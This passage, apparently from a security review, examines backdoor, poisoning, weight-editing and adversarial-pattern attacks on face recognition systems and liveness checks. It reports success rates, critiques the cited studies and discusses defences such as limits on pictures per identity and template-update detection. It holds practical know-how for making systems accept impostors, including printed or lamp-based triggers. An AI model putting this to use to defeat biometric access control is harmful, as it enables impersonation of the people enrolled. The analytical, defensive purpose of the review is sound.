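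The table shows the share of same-person pairs that the networks rejected when the trigger was absent and the threshold allowed one false match in 1,000. It also shows the lowest and highest All-to-One success rates of the clean-label attacks across the seven collections.

| Extractor | False rejections, clean network | False rejections, poison-label patch | Success, clean-label patch | Success, clean-label stripes |
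|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNetV2 | 16.7% | 14.5% | 0.5–7.3% | 9.4–33.9% |
| IRSE50 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 1.6–13.7% | 36.4–59.6% |
| MobileFaceNet | 7.3% | 8.5% | 0.1–3.5% | 24.9–61.9% |
| ResNet50 | 5.8% | 5.4% | 0.1–2.5% | 6.0–22.8% |
| RobFaceNet | 11.7% | 11.9% | 0.3–6.0% | 44.1–83.8% |

Three of the five backdoored networks rejected fewer same-person pairs than their clean counterparts. This probably has little to do with the backdoor, because the backdoored networks had 70 more passes of training. A fair comparison would need clean networks with the same extra training. The largest decline was in MobileFaceNet, whose false rejections rose from 15.3% to 20.1% at a stricter threshold of one false match in 10,000. A buyer who tested only the backdoored network would have no reason to find either number suspicious. Each network design was paired with only one type of margin, so the table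 cannot show whether SphereFace, CosFace or ArcFace is the most resistant.

The IRSE50 results should be read with caution. Le Roux and colleagues report accuracy and the area under the curve, which is the probability that a random same-person pair gets a higher similarity than a random pair of different people. An area of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the clean-label network with stripes, they report an accuracy of 99.8% on one collection but an area of only 0.707, and these cannot both be right. For the poison-label network with stripes, they report an accuracy of 64.4% and an area of 0.999.

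The accuracies in the poison-label and clean-label rows appear to have been swapped. Exchanging them would explain the results for the two patch networks and would agree with the text, which says the clean-label one failed to train properly. The stripe results would remain unclear, because both stripe networks had normal false rejection rates of 4 to 5% on a separate test set. If either network had lost its ability to tell people apart, its success rate would be meaningless. The other four designs support the main finding without IRSE50.

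### Clean-label attacks

Clean-label poisoning, which alters only the target's own pictures, barely worked with the small patch. The rates of a few per cent in the table are about what ordinary false matches would produce. The attack probably failed because the network can recognise the target from the face, so the trigger adds no information that would lower the penalty. In a poison-label attack, the trigger is the only feature the network can use to match a poisoned picture to the target's label.

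The clean-label attack may also have used very few altered pictures. Le Roux and colleagues give its poisoning rate as 30% and define the rate as a share of the whole training set. That definition cannot apply here, because the altered pictures all come from one person and the average person in MS1MV2 has about 68 pictures. If they instead altered 30% of the target's own pictures, that would be only about 20 for an average target, compared with 290,000 in the poison-label attack.

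Stripes appear to do much better, with success rates of 25 to 62% on MobileFaceNet. However, Le Roux and colleagues give no rate for stripes on a clean extractor in the same test collections, and the pipeline result for clean networks suggests that it could be high. They also trained networks on striped pictures of many different people, labelled with their correct names. This training did not link the stripes to one person, yet MobileFaceNet matched 46% of striped pairs and RobFaceNet 85%. Much of the apparent clean-label success may therefore come from the stripes themselves rather than from a backdoor.

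The same doubt applies to the best clean-label result, a 100% success rate on MobileFaceNet with a patterned mask as the trigger. The pattern comes from *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024), where an insider enrols with such a mask in a system whose networks are all clean. Because such a mask can make strangers match without any poisoning, the success rate is a poor test of whether the poisoning worked.

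An attacker who chose the pictures carefully might do better than these figures. *Wicked Oddities* examines an attacker who supplies data only for the target and knows nothing about the model or the other people in the training set. Choosing which of the target's samples to alter made clean-label attacks more effective on several benchmark datasets. Nobody has shown that careful selection is enough to make a small patch work on an extractor trained with a large margin loss.

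### How few poisoned pictures are enough

Le Roux and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate for one attack, the poison-label patch on MobileFaceNet. The numbers of pictures in the table are calculated from the size of MS1MV2. The last column gives the average number of altered pictures in each batch, the group of 1,024 pictures that the network processed before each adjustment.

| Poisoning rate | Altered pictures | Success rate over seven collections | Altered pictures per batch |
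|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 290,000 | 100% | 51 |
| 0.01 | 58,000 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.005 | 29,000 | 99.9–100% | 5 |
| 0.001 | 5,800 | 96.1–99.3% | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 2,900 | 99.5–100% | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 580 | 0.4–4.2% | 0.1 |

The attack hardly weakens as the rate falls to 0.0005, but it fails completely at 0.0001. The matches that remain at 0.0001 are probably ordinary errors, because they are rarest on the easiest collection and most common on one with large pose differences, where clean networks also make the most mistakes. The success rate is slightly lower at 0.001 than at 0.0005, which suggests that results vary by chance by a few percentage points between training runs.

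Le Roux and colleagues attribute the sudden failure to forgetting. When many batches in a row contain no altered picture, each adjustment slightly weakens the network's response to the trigger, and the next altered picture comes too late to restore it. This is consistent with the share of batches that contain no altered picture, which is about 60% at a rate of 0.0005 and about 90% at 0.0001. But the network tolerates some gaps, since the attack still works almost every time at 0.0005.

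Another possibility is that 580 pictures are too few to teach the network a trigger that works on any face. Changing the batch size while keeping the poisoning rate fixed would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include such a test. The answer matters to defenders because, if forgetting is the cause, the safe number of poisoned pictures depends on how the victim trains the network, and a larger batch would let an attack succeed with fewer of them.

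Even the smallest successful attack is easy to spot in the data because it puts 2,900 pictures under one name, while the average person in the collection has 68. Le Roux and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of pictures per identity. They did not test an attacker who spreads the triggered pictures over many names to stay under such a limit, but their experiments on Master Face attacks are relevant to this case.

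### Master Face attacks

Le Roux and colleagues tried two ways of planting a Master Face backdoor, which would let a triggered face match many enrolled people without an insider's help. In the poison-label version, they added the trigger to random pictures and shuffled the names on those pictures. In the other version, they left the names correct and added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{face}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\lVert e_i^{\text{clean}} - e_j^{\text{pois}}\rVert_2$$

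Here $L_{\text{face}}$ is the ordinary large margin loss. The new term is the average distance between $n$ clean and $m$ triggered embeddings, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Training with this term pulls the embeddings of triggered faces towards those of everybody else. The attacker has to control training for this version, as in the attack by Voth and colleagues.

Neither version worked. The highest success rate was 15.2%, for shuffled names and stripes on GhostFaceNetV2. That was on a collection of frontal and profile views, where this extractor is weak even without an attack. On the easiest collection, the success rate for the same network was only 0.9%. The version with the altered loss never exceeded 9.4%.

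Geometry explains much of this failure. A large margin loss spreads identities apart, so that the embeddings of different people are close to perpendicular. If a vector of length 1 has similarities $c_1, \dots, c_k$ with $k$ perpendicular vectors, the squares of these similarities add up to at most 1. To reach a threshold $\delta$ with all of them, it therefore needs

$$k\,\delta^2 \leq 1$$

One face can match at most four such people at a threshold of 0.5 and at most eleven at 0.3, a very small share of a gallery of thousands.

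An attacker could in principle get around this limit by tilting everyone's embedding towards one common direction. If each embedding had a similarity of 0.6 to that direction, a trigger that produced it would match everybody at a threshold of 0.5. Two strangers without the trigger would have a similarity of about 0.36, still below the threshold. The extra term in the loss rewards this tilt, but the tilt also makes different people's embeddings more similar, which the large margin loss penalises. In these experiments, the large margin loss had the stronger effect.

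The earlier "master key" attack by Guo and colleagues, which let one person pass as any enrolled user, does not contradict this, because the limit on similarities does not apply when the match decision is trained. They attacked a Siamese network, which passes two pictures through the same layers, and the match decision was trained as part of that network.

Shuffled names did make the networks match two faces that both carried the trigger, as in an All-to-One attack. Le Roux and colleagues found that the networks from the failed poison-label Master Face attacks matched between 95.5 and 100% of such pairs. One of these networks, GhostFaceNetV2 with the patch, could not tell anyone apart, so its result does not count, but the other designs had trained normally.

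They offer no detailed explanation, but the loss suggests one. If the names on triggered pictures are random, nothing in the face helps to predict them, so the network does best by giving all triggered pictures roughly the same embedding, at a similar distance from every identity. Triggered faces then match each other and nobody else. The Master Face results fit this account, since the success rate on MobileFaceNet, ResNet50 and IRSE50 was at or near 0.0%, lower than ordinary errors would lead one to expect. An attacker may therefore be able to plant an All-to-One backdoor without concentrating the triggered pictures under one name, and a limit on pictures per identity would not stop that.

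This variant seems less robust, however. In the pipeline tests, where the trigger is added to the original photograph before detection and alignment, the same networks (again excluding GhostFaceNetV2) matched only 0.6 to 12.3% of pairs with the patch. Networks that had learned to associate the patch with a single identity still matched more than 95%.

### Backdoors made by editing weights

Unnervik counts changes to a network's weights as backdoor attacks, alongside changes to its training data. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) backdoor a finished extractor without retraining it, by applying a linear transformation to its last weight matrix. The only data they need are some pictures of the people they want to affect. The backdoor has no trigger and responds to ordinary pictures of those people.

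Zehavi and colleagues define two kinds of backdoor. Merged Classes makes the system accept two chosen people as the same person. It resembles a One-to-One attack but works in both directions. Shattered Class makes the system treat any two pictures of one person as pictures of different people, which could keep that person off a watch list or prevent cameras from linking sightings of them.

The cones described above help explain why a linear transformation is enough. Flattening the embedding space along the line that connects the centres of two people's cones makes the centres coincide, so the matcher can no longer separate the two people. Anyone else's embedding is nearly perpendicular to that line in a space of 512 dimensions, so the flattening barely changes it.

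To shatter one person's identity, the attacker would instead flatten the space along the direction of that person's centre. This removes what the person's pictures have in common and leaves only their deviations, $u$ and $v$ in the earlier formula, which are nearly unrelated. For two pictures each 30 degrees from the centre, the similarity drops from about 0.75 to about 0.

Zehavi and colleagues tested their attacks on FaceNet, a widely used older extractor. When they merged the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, who look nothing alike, the system classified their pictures as the same person 98.5% of the time. Merged Classes succeeded in 94.8% of comparisons on average across pairs of people in a standard test collection, compared with the roughly 37% they reported for an earlier weight-editing attack. When they shattered ten celebrities one at a time, the network failed to match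 two pictures of the same celebrity 97.0 to 98.3% of the time. In most experiments, accuracy for everyone else fell by less than 0.05%.

Several such backdoors can coexist in one network. When Zehavi and colleagues shattered all ten celebrities in the same network, the success rate for each fell by at most about one percentage point. Different attackers could therefore edit the same public model one after another without knowing of each other. Backdoors planted by further training interfere more, because a network tends to forget old behaviour when it learns from new data. An edit to the last layer also looks like fine-tuning, a common, legitimate practice in which developers retrain only the final layers for a particular task. An attacker could download a public model, edit it and upload it again as an improved version.

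Merged Classes is less flexible than poisoning. It works only for two people whose pictures the attacker has when editing the weights, whereas anyone who shows the trigger can use an All-to-One backdoor. The attacker also needs access to the finished network, which someone who only contributes training pictures does not have. However, neither person has to wear or hold anything, at enrolment or later. A liveness check has no odd pattern to detect, because the impostor is a live person with an unaltered face.

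## Laboratory tests of the liveness check and of enrolment

The liveness check is meant to stop impostors, but it is a trained network, so an attacker can plant a backdoor in it, as in the detector or the extractor. Enrolment is also vulnerable, because anyone who can influence which embedding the system stores under a name can cause false matches, even if every network in the pipeline is free of backdoors.

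### Spoofs relabelled as live

To backdoor a liveness check, Le Roux and colleagues took training pictures of spoofs, added a trigger to the face and changed the label to "live", with a poisoning rate of 10%. The trigger is the only thing in these pictures that doesn't indicate a spoof, so the network learns to treat it as proof of a live person.

They trained two network designs, AENet and MobileNetV2, on CelebA-Spoof, a public collection of live and spoofed faces. The triggers were a small square of random noise, a pair of glasses, faint sine-wave stripes and a TrojanNN pattern, which is optimised to activate one chosen neuron. The table gives the share of triggered spoofs that each network accepted as live and the network's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where it rejects live faces as often as it accepts ordinary spoofs.

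| Trigger in training | AENet, equal error rate | AENet, triggered spoofs accepted | MobileNetV2, equal error rate | MobileNetV2, triggered spoofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 2.8% | – | 4.5% | – |
| Noise patch | 3.4% | 99.9% | 4.5% | 100% |
| Glasses | 2.2% | 100% | 5.5% | 100% |
| Stripes | 2.2% | 100% | 3.4% | 100% |
| TrojanNN | 2.0% | 100% | 4.0% | 100% |

The backdoors barely reduced the networks' accuracy. Five of the eight backdoored networks have a lower equal error rate than the clean network of the same design, probably because of chance differences between training runs. The success rates are too close to 100% to show which trigger is best. Only one poisoning rate was tested, so the results don't show how little poisoning would be enough. The test was also easy for the attacker, because software placed the trigger on a cropped face, as it had in training.

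Le Roux and colleagues count their use of simple two-class networks among the main limitations of their work. They had little access to the private datasets and expert methods that companies use. A commercial check may also use other evidence, such as an infrared image, in which a printed trigger could look quite different or not appear. Commercial liveness networks might not learn a backdoor as easily as basic ones evidently do.

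### Flickering videos

The idea is several years older. In *Luminance-based video backdoor attack against anti-spoofing rebroadcast detection*, Bhalerao, Kallas and colleagues (2019) describe what they believe to be the first backdoor in an anti-spoofing system. They attacked a network that classifies a video as showing either a live person or a recording played to the camera. The trigger has to survive being shown on a screen and recorded again, so they made the brightness of the whole frame rise and fall slowly in a sine wave. Moving or rotating the picture does not destroy this trigger. The attack worked best when they also falsified the labels.

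The group behind the "master key" attack later looked for a version without false labels. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection*, report that the brightness trigger needed changes to more than half of the live videos in this setting, and a very visible flicker. Their own trigger changes only blue light, to which the eye is least sensitive. In frame $j$, software multiplies the blue value of every pixel by

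$$(1-\Delta) + \Delta\cos\frac{2\pi(j-1)}{T}$$

With a period $T$ of two frames, this factor alternates between 1 and $1-2\Delta$. They used $\Delta = 0.07$ in training, which dims the blue by 14% in every second frame. An impostor can use a stronger flicker later, and they tested $\Delta$ up to 0.3, which dims the blue by 60%.

Clean-label poisoning has the same weakness against the liveness check as against the extractor, because the network can recognise a live video without the trigger. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a substitute network and poisoned the live videos that were hardest for it to classify. In a refined version, they also added a faint disturbance that kept the substitute from detecting the usual signs of a live person.

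The training set contained 410 live videos and 1,200 replays of 15 people, and the test used 1,600 replays of 20 other people. Poisoning 30% of the live videos at random let at most 4.9% of triggered replays pass. Choosing the hardest videos instead raised this to 79% with the strongest flicker, and the added disturbance raised it to 99%. With 10% of the live videos poisoned, fewer than 6% of triggered replays passed in every version. Poisoning 30% by either selective method lowered accuracy on ordinary videos from about 99% to about 97%.

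However, they added the flicker to the test videos with software. A fast flicker is harder to see than a slow one, but a door camera would probably capture it intact only if the screen and camera were synchronized.

A backdoored liveness check can remove the need for an insider. If Ben plays a video of Anna that contains the trigger, the check accepts it, and a clean extractor can match it to Anna's ordinary record. This works only if Anna is still recognisable with the trigger. Guo and colleagues tested this with a network that identified 50 enrolled people. It made no mistakes with or without the flicker they used as a trigger, but the test was easy because the training and test frames came from the same videos. Triggers such as stripes or glasses might change the embedding more. For their backdoored liveness checks, Le Roux and colleagues measured matches only between faces that both carried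 the trigger, so their results do not show whether a face with the trigger would match an ordinary record.

### A pattern that makes strangers match

In an All-to-One backdoor attack, the attacker trains the extractor to respond to a trigger. In *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, Chen, Shen and colleagues leave the extractor unaltered and search for a pattern to which it already responds. They call the method FIBA (Facial Identity Backdoor Attack), but the pattern is an adversarial example that enters the database at enrolment, and the network has no backdoor.

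They first measured which parts of the face matter most to the extractor. In 1,000 pairs of pictures of different people, they covered the same region in both pictures and compared the embeddings. Covering the eyes and nose made the embeddings much more similar, while covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. The most effective FIBA pattern therefore covers the eye region, hiding features that set people apart and putting the same artificial features on everyone.

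Software adjusts the pattern $p$ to maximise the average similarity

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(f(x_i \oplus p),\, f(x_v \oplus p)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the extractor, $x_v$ is a picture of the insider, $x_1$ to $x_n$ are pictures of strangers, and $\oplus\, p$ means that the face wears the pattern. Further terms keep the colours smooth enough to print and the edges inconspicuous. The software optimises the pattern on several extractors at once and varies its brightness, position and sharpness to help it work against unknown systems. The insider then enrols wearing the pattern, and anyone who wears a copy should match that record. The attacker needs no pictures of the future impostors.

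Chen and colleagues used one extractor, MobileFace, to make patterns for five insiders, and tested each pattern on 500 pictures of other people. At a threshold of 0.35, MobileFace matched all the pictures to the insider. Five other extractors, not used to make the patterns, matched 98 to 100% of the celebrity pictures in one collection, compared with less than 1% when nobody wore a pattern.

An ordinary adversarial patch, which has to move the impostor's embedding to the insider's normal one, had a success rate of only 24 to 69% on the same five extractors. FIBA has an easier task because both the impostor and the insider wear the pattern. However, its success depended on good pictures for making the pattern, and with a lower-quality collection the rate fell to 52% in the worst case.

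Le Roux and colleagues repeated the attack with a pattern optimised on other extractors. A liveness check rejected most of the faces, but a clean MobileFaceNet matched 97.1% of the pairs of different people that reached it.

Chen and colleagues also attacked five commercial recognition services. In the digital test, they pasted the pattern into 500 pictures. In the physical test, five volunteers enrolled with printed patterns and five others tried to match them, which gave 25 combinations.

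| Service | Success with pasted patterns | Success with printed patterns |
|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 24 of 25 |
| Face++ | 100% | 24 of 25 |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 14 of 25 |
| Tencent | 42.7% | 8 of 25 |
| Huawei | 18.6% | 2 of 25 |

The services differ greatly, and the reason is unknown. Chen and colleagues suggest that Tencent and Huawei may use more robust networks or detect the patterns.

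Chen and colleagues then tested three commercial devices with built-in liveness checks, allowing each impostor up to three attempts to adjust the pattern. The devices accepted 25, 13 and 5 of the 25 combinations of impostor and insider. (The paper gives the middle result as 42%, but 13 of 25 is 52%.) When the impostors also wore face masks, which hid most of their remaining features, all three devices accepted all 25. A device had to identify the right one of five insiders, so simply accepting every face would not have produced this result. Still, only five people played the impostors. The tests of lighting and camera angle are weaker evidence, because the researchers simulated both by editing pictures.

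Chen and colleagues tried to make one extractor more resistant by training it to tell perturbed faces apart. Faces with the pattern became less similar at first, but then the extractor's accuracy on ordinary faces fell quickly and the similarity rose again.

### Moving a stored template towards the attacker

FIBA needs somebody to enrol with the pattern. *Biometric Backdoors*, by Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, describes an attack that needs no accomplice. It targets systems that add newly accepted embeddings to a person's template, the set of stored embeddings, to keep up with changes such as ageing, beards and glasses. The paper's example is Apple's Face ID, as Apple described it in 2017.

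The attacker has one photograph of the victim and wears coloured glasses that bring the attacker's embedding just close enough to the victim's for the system to accept it. The system adds this embedding to the template, which moves slightly towards the attacker. The attacker repeats this with new glasses each time until the system accepts the attacker without glasses. The system still accepts the victim, who has no reason to enrol again.

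Suppose, for simplicity, that embeddings are points on a line. The victim's ten stored embeddings are at 0, the attacker's bare face is at 1.4, and the system accepts anything within 0.95 of the template's average. The attacker first presents a face at 0.9, which moves the average to 0.08. If every new face is 0.9 beyond the current average, the average reaches 0.46 after the seventh, and the system accepts the bare face because it is now 0.94 away. A system that compares a new face with the closest stored embedding would accept the bare face after the first new face, because 1.4 is 0.5 away from 0.9.

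Lovisotto and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims with three extractors. They counted an attack as successful when the system accepted at least half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses. The table gives the range across the extractors when old and new embeddings count equally. The last rule uses a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary around the stored embeddings.

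| How the system compares a new face | Success after 1 injection | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the template's average | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With the closest stored embedding | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| With a one-class support vector machine | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

The system rejected the victims barely more often than before. However, these attackers knew the extractor. When Lovisotto and colleagues designed the glasses on one extractor and used them against another, the success rate after ten injections fell to between 5% and 30%. They also used software to add the glasses to existing photographs, and the experiment did not include a liveness check.

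Their detection method uses the direction of the updates. Poisoned embeddings all pull the template towards the attacker, whereas genuine changes usually vary more in direction. For each update, software calculates the vector between the new embedding and the template's average, then measures the cosine similarity between this vector and the one from the previous update. A high similarity suggests poisoning.

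In a test with more than 1.1 million genuine updates, the equal error rate was 5.4 to 7.9%, so the method would wrongly flag roughly one genuine update in fifteen. Updates in which the user wore glasses or sunglasses were the hardest to distinguish from poisoning, with equal error rates of 11 to 15%. The method detected more than 99% of attacks at the second injection, when the system still accepted less than 6% of the attacker's own pictures.

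That result comes from a system that compares faces with the template's average. The method needs two updates to make a comparison, so it cannot prevent the first false acceptance when one injection is enough, as it often was with the closest-embedding rule. The test also used uninterrupted sequences of poisoned updates. If the victim logged in between two injections, consecutive updates might no longer point in the same direction, and software that compared only consecutive updates could miss the attack.

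### What the insider contributes

FIBA and a backdoored extractor both depend on an insider who enrols with the trigger, and the rules for enrolment determine how hard that is. Chen and colleagues surveyed 73 users of face recognition and found that they often enrolled by uploading a picture or taking one with a device. Supervision was rare. Most participants were university students, so the findings apply more to campus gates and phone apps than to border control. Uploading also helps the attacker, because the trigger enters the database without distortion from printing or a camera.

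For an attacker who already has an insider, the main advantage of a backdoored extractor is a smaller trigger, a noise patch instead of a pattern over the eyes. But the attacker has to corrupt a supplier or a dataset, which FIBA does not require. If nobody looks at the enrolment picture, the smaller trigger may not be worth that effort. A buyer who could prove that every network in the pipeline was clean would still have to worry about who enrols, what they wear at enrolment, and how the system updates its records.

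## Trials with printed and worn triggers

In most of the tests described so far, software pasted the trigger into a finished picture, often with the same size, colours and position as in training. Li, Zhai and colleagues noted in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) that most attacks in backdoor research as a whole used a static trigger of this kind. An impostor at a door has to wear or hold up a real object, and its appearance in the picture depends on the camera, the light and how the impostor positions it.

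### What happens to an object in front of a camera

The trigger's size in the image depends on its distance from the camera. If a square 6 centimetres wide appears 60 pixels wide at one metre, it appears 30 pixels wide at two metres and 120 pixels wide at half a metre. The face detector works on the whole image, so a detector backdoor has to respond to all these sizes. The extractor gets a crop in which alignment has scaled the face so that the eyes are about 45 pixels apart. If the person's eyes are 6.3 centimetres apart, a 6-centimetre square stuck to the face is about 43 pixels wide in the crop at any distance.

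Alignment doesn't keep the size of an object constant in the crop if the object is held in front of the face. If Ben stands one metre from the camera and holds the square 20 centimetres in front of his face, the square is 80 centimetres from the lens. It appears 25% wider than it would against his face, or about 53 pixels wide in the crop. If he stands half a metre from the camera and holds it the same distance from his face, it is about 71 pixels wide.

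Angle and light also affect how a printed trigger appears in the image. A flat square turned 60 degrees away from the camera appears half as wide, and fingers can hide its edges. Cameras adjust exposure and colour balance automatically, so the same piece of paper can have different pixel values in the morning and in the evening. Printers cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show.

The pipeline then resizes and rotates the picture, which mixes neighbouring pixels and damages a pattern of fine noise more than a large plain area. Cropping then removes anything too far from the face. The trigger can also disturb the landmarks used for alignment. In simulations by Le Roux and colleagues, a patterned mask raised a clean detector's average landmark error from 14 to 28 pixels.

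### How much distortion a backdoor tolerates

Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, measured the effect of such changes one at a time on a backdoored network published by another team. The network assigned every picture to one of 2,622 people, and a square pattern caused it to output one particular person. With the trigger exactly as in training, the attack succeeded on 89% of pictures of those 2,622 people and on almost all pictures of strangers.

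Moving the trigger or covering part of it could stop the attack. Shrinking the trigger weakened the attack more than enlarging it did, and covering its centre or upper left weakened the attack more than covering an equal area elsewhere. Sharpening had little effect, and JPEG compression lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point when the trigger was otherwise unchanged. Pasquini and Böhme found no imperceptible distortion that reduced the success rate below 50%.

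Some of these successes were not due to the trigger. The attack worked best on pictures in which the square did not touch the face, but the faces in those pictures were small. Even the clean network identified only 54% of them correctly, and the backdoored network identified 32% of them as the attacker's target without any trigger. Retraining had evidently biased it towards the target when its confidence was low.

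Pasquini and Böhme then printed the trigger, mounted it on a rigid board with a handle and asked eight volunteers to hold it beside their faces in front of a webcam. The volunteers were in different rooms with different lighting. The printed trigger succeeded about as often as a pasted one in the same position, although the network was usually less confident.

The volunteers could see themselves on a screen and moved the board until it matched a red frame, and the test pictures come from the moments when it matched. The trial is therefore good evidence that the backdoor still works with a printed trigger, room light and a webcam, but it gives little evidence about whether an impostor would hold the trigger in the right place without a frame to follow.

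### Stickers, sunglasses and a bandana

The largest early trial, by Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2021) in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, used objects that people might wear anyway. They photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects, indoors and outdoors, using one model of phone. Of the 3,205 pictures, 535 showed no trigger. They took three networks already trained on faces, replaced the last layer of each with one that had an output for each volunteer, and retrained only the last two layers.

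In the main test, a quarter of the training pictures showed someone wearing the object and were labeled with the target's name. In a harder test, the list also included 65 public figures, one of whom was the target. The attacker could add pictures of only the ten volunteers. The table gives the success rates.

| Object | VGG16, 10 people | DenseNet, 10 people | ResNet50, 10 people | VGG16, 75 people |
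|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% | 85% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 97% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 68% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | – |

Earrings were the exception and worked poorly as triggers. Their highest success rate, 85% on DenseNet, came from a network that identified only 63% of ordinary pictures correctly, so its owner would have noticed a problem. Wenger and colleagues traced the failure to the earrings' position. When they used editing software to move other triggers off the face, the success rate fell from 99% to 81% for sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana. The networks relied mostly on the middle of the face and very little on its edges.

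The training method may have contributed to this. The attack could not change the earlier layers of each network, which had already learned which parts of a picture matter for recognition. An attacker who poisons the data used to train an entire extractor might be able to make it respond to an earring, if the earring is inside the crop.

Wenger and colleagues also found that when they pasted sunglasses and bandanas into the training pictures with software, the real objects activated the backdoor about as well as pasted ones. This makes poisoning much easier, because an attacker can edit existing pictures instead of photographing people wearing the trigger.

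Like the other early studies, this one used networks that recognize only a fixed list of people, so its success rates are hard to apply to an open-set system. The people who activated the backdoor also appeared in the poisoned training pictures, and the test pictures came from the same collection, whereas the impostor in an All-to-One attack is normally someone who isn't in the training data.

### Training on many transformed views

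In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, Xue, He and colleagues (2021) made the related criticism that the volunteers in the trial by Wenger and colleagues faced the camera at a suitable distance and that the test pictures closely resembled the poisoned ones. They proposed changing the poisoned pictures during training to prepare the network for worse conditions.

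The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, where it is known as Expectation over Transformation. There, software adjusts a pattern until it works on average over many simulated views. For a backdoor, the pattern stays fixed and training adjusts the network instead, to lower the average penalty

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(t(x \oplus p),\, y)\big]$$

Here $x \oplus p$ is a face with the trigger, $t$ is a random transformation such as a rotation or a change in brightness, $y$ is the target's name and $L$ is the training loss. The transformations make the trigger look different each time, so only features that most views share help the network lower the average loss. Without them, the network could lower the loss by responding to an accidental detail, such as an edge in one exact position.

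In every round of training, Xue and colleagues transformed each poisoned picture with a probability of 50%. The transformations changed the picture's size by up to 20%, altered its viewing angle, rotation and brightness, and added noise. They retrained the last three layers of the VGGFace recogniser on 100 people, then photographed an attacker wearing a black square, a black triangle or black-framed glasses. For each trigger, they repeated the attack with five targets and 20 photographs per target. The table gives the average success rates.

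| Trigger | Easy conditions, ordinary training | Easy conditions, transformed views | Difficult conditions, ordinary training | Difficult conditions, transformed views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Square on chin | 87% | 97% | 10% | 75% |
| Triangle | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |

With ordinary training, a backdoor that worked almost perfectly in easy conditions nearly disappeared in difficult ones. This is a strong reason not to judge physical attacks by frontal photographs. The exact numbers are less informative because Xue and colleagues describe the difficult conditions only as a mixture of distances, angles and lighting. The experiment was also another closed-list test.

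An attacker who only supplies pictures cannot transform them anew in every training round, but could supply many copies that are already transformed. The victim may also transform the pictures, since developers routinely apply random changes to training pictures to make networks more accurate, a practice called augmentation. Wenger and colleagues flipped, rotated and shifted all their training pictures for this reason, including the poisoned ones. Augmentation can help a network recognise a tilted trigger, just as it helps the network recognise Anna with her head tilted.

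### Stripes from a lamp

An impostor cannot simply stick on a diffuse trigger, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) produced one with a lamp in *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*. Many cameras read a picture line by line, so if a lamp switches on and off several hundred times a second, some lines come out brighter than others and stripes appear across the face. People see steady light because they rarely notice flicker above about 70 times a second. Lamps of different colours add coloured stripes.

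For face verification, the attacker does not alter the network. The victim enrols under the lamp without knowing about it, so the stored embedding comes from a striped face. The impostor later stands under a similar lamp and hopes that the shared stripes will make the two embeddings similar. Chen and colleagues similarly had insiders wear printed patterns at enrolment, but this attack does not need the enrolled person's cooperation.

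In simulations, coloured stripes made a clean recogniser accept 82% of impostors within three attempts, compared with 34% for stripes of one colour. Li and colleagues then tested the lamp on two phone models with five volunteers, who formed ten pairs. Under normal light, the systems recognised every victim and never confused two people. With the lamp half a metre from the phone, between 10% and 40% of attacks succeeded within three attempts, depending on the setting.

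The 40% success rate came from four successes in ten pairs, so the true rate could lie between roughly 12% and 74%. Even so, the observed rate was well below the simulated result for coloured stripes. Li and colleagues suggest several reasons, including sensor noise, automatic exposure and differences between the volunteers and the pictures used to choose the light pattern. Stripes of different colours also appeared in different places than in the simulation. In a test with one of the phones, the attack succeeded 20% of the time with the lamp one metre away and failed at 1.5 metres.

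In the laboratory tests of extractors, software pasted the stripe triggers evenly over every face. An attacker using a real lamp has much less control over where the stripes fall and how strong they are.

### Printed detector triggers

The 2026 version of *SoK* reports the most recent of these trials, which test the kind of pipeline described here. Le Roux and colleagues printed their two detector triggers on white paper and held them in front of a Logitech C920 webcam.

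In the Face Generation Attack, the detector detected a face on the paper, and the survival rate was above 95% when the insider and the impostor used the same pattern. In the group's simulation of one pipeline, such triggers survived at most 72% of the time because the liveness check rejected many of them.

One possible reason is that the simulation placed triggers in many different photographs, while a sheet of paper in front of one webcam looks nearly the same every time. If the liveness check accepts it once, it will probably accept it again, and even a clean extractor should produce similar features for two pictures of the same sheet. Le Roux and colleagues do not give the number of attempts, and it is unclear whether they counted those in which the paper failed the liveness check at enrolment. The result shows that the attack can work with a real object, but 95% is not a reliable estimate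 of its success rate.

The Landmark Shift Attack was less stable. In the live video, the reported landmarks flickered between their true positions and the false ones, and Le Roux and colleagues did not calculate a survival rate. They do not explain the flicker, but the trigger's small size may be part of the reason. In training, the trigger was a blue square one tenth as wide as the shorter side of the face box. If that side is 100 pixels long, the square is only 10 pixels wide, so a little blur or a small change in light could stop it from activating the backdoor.

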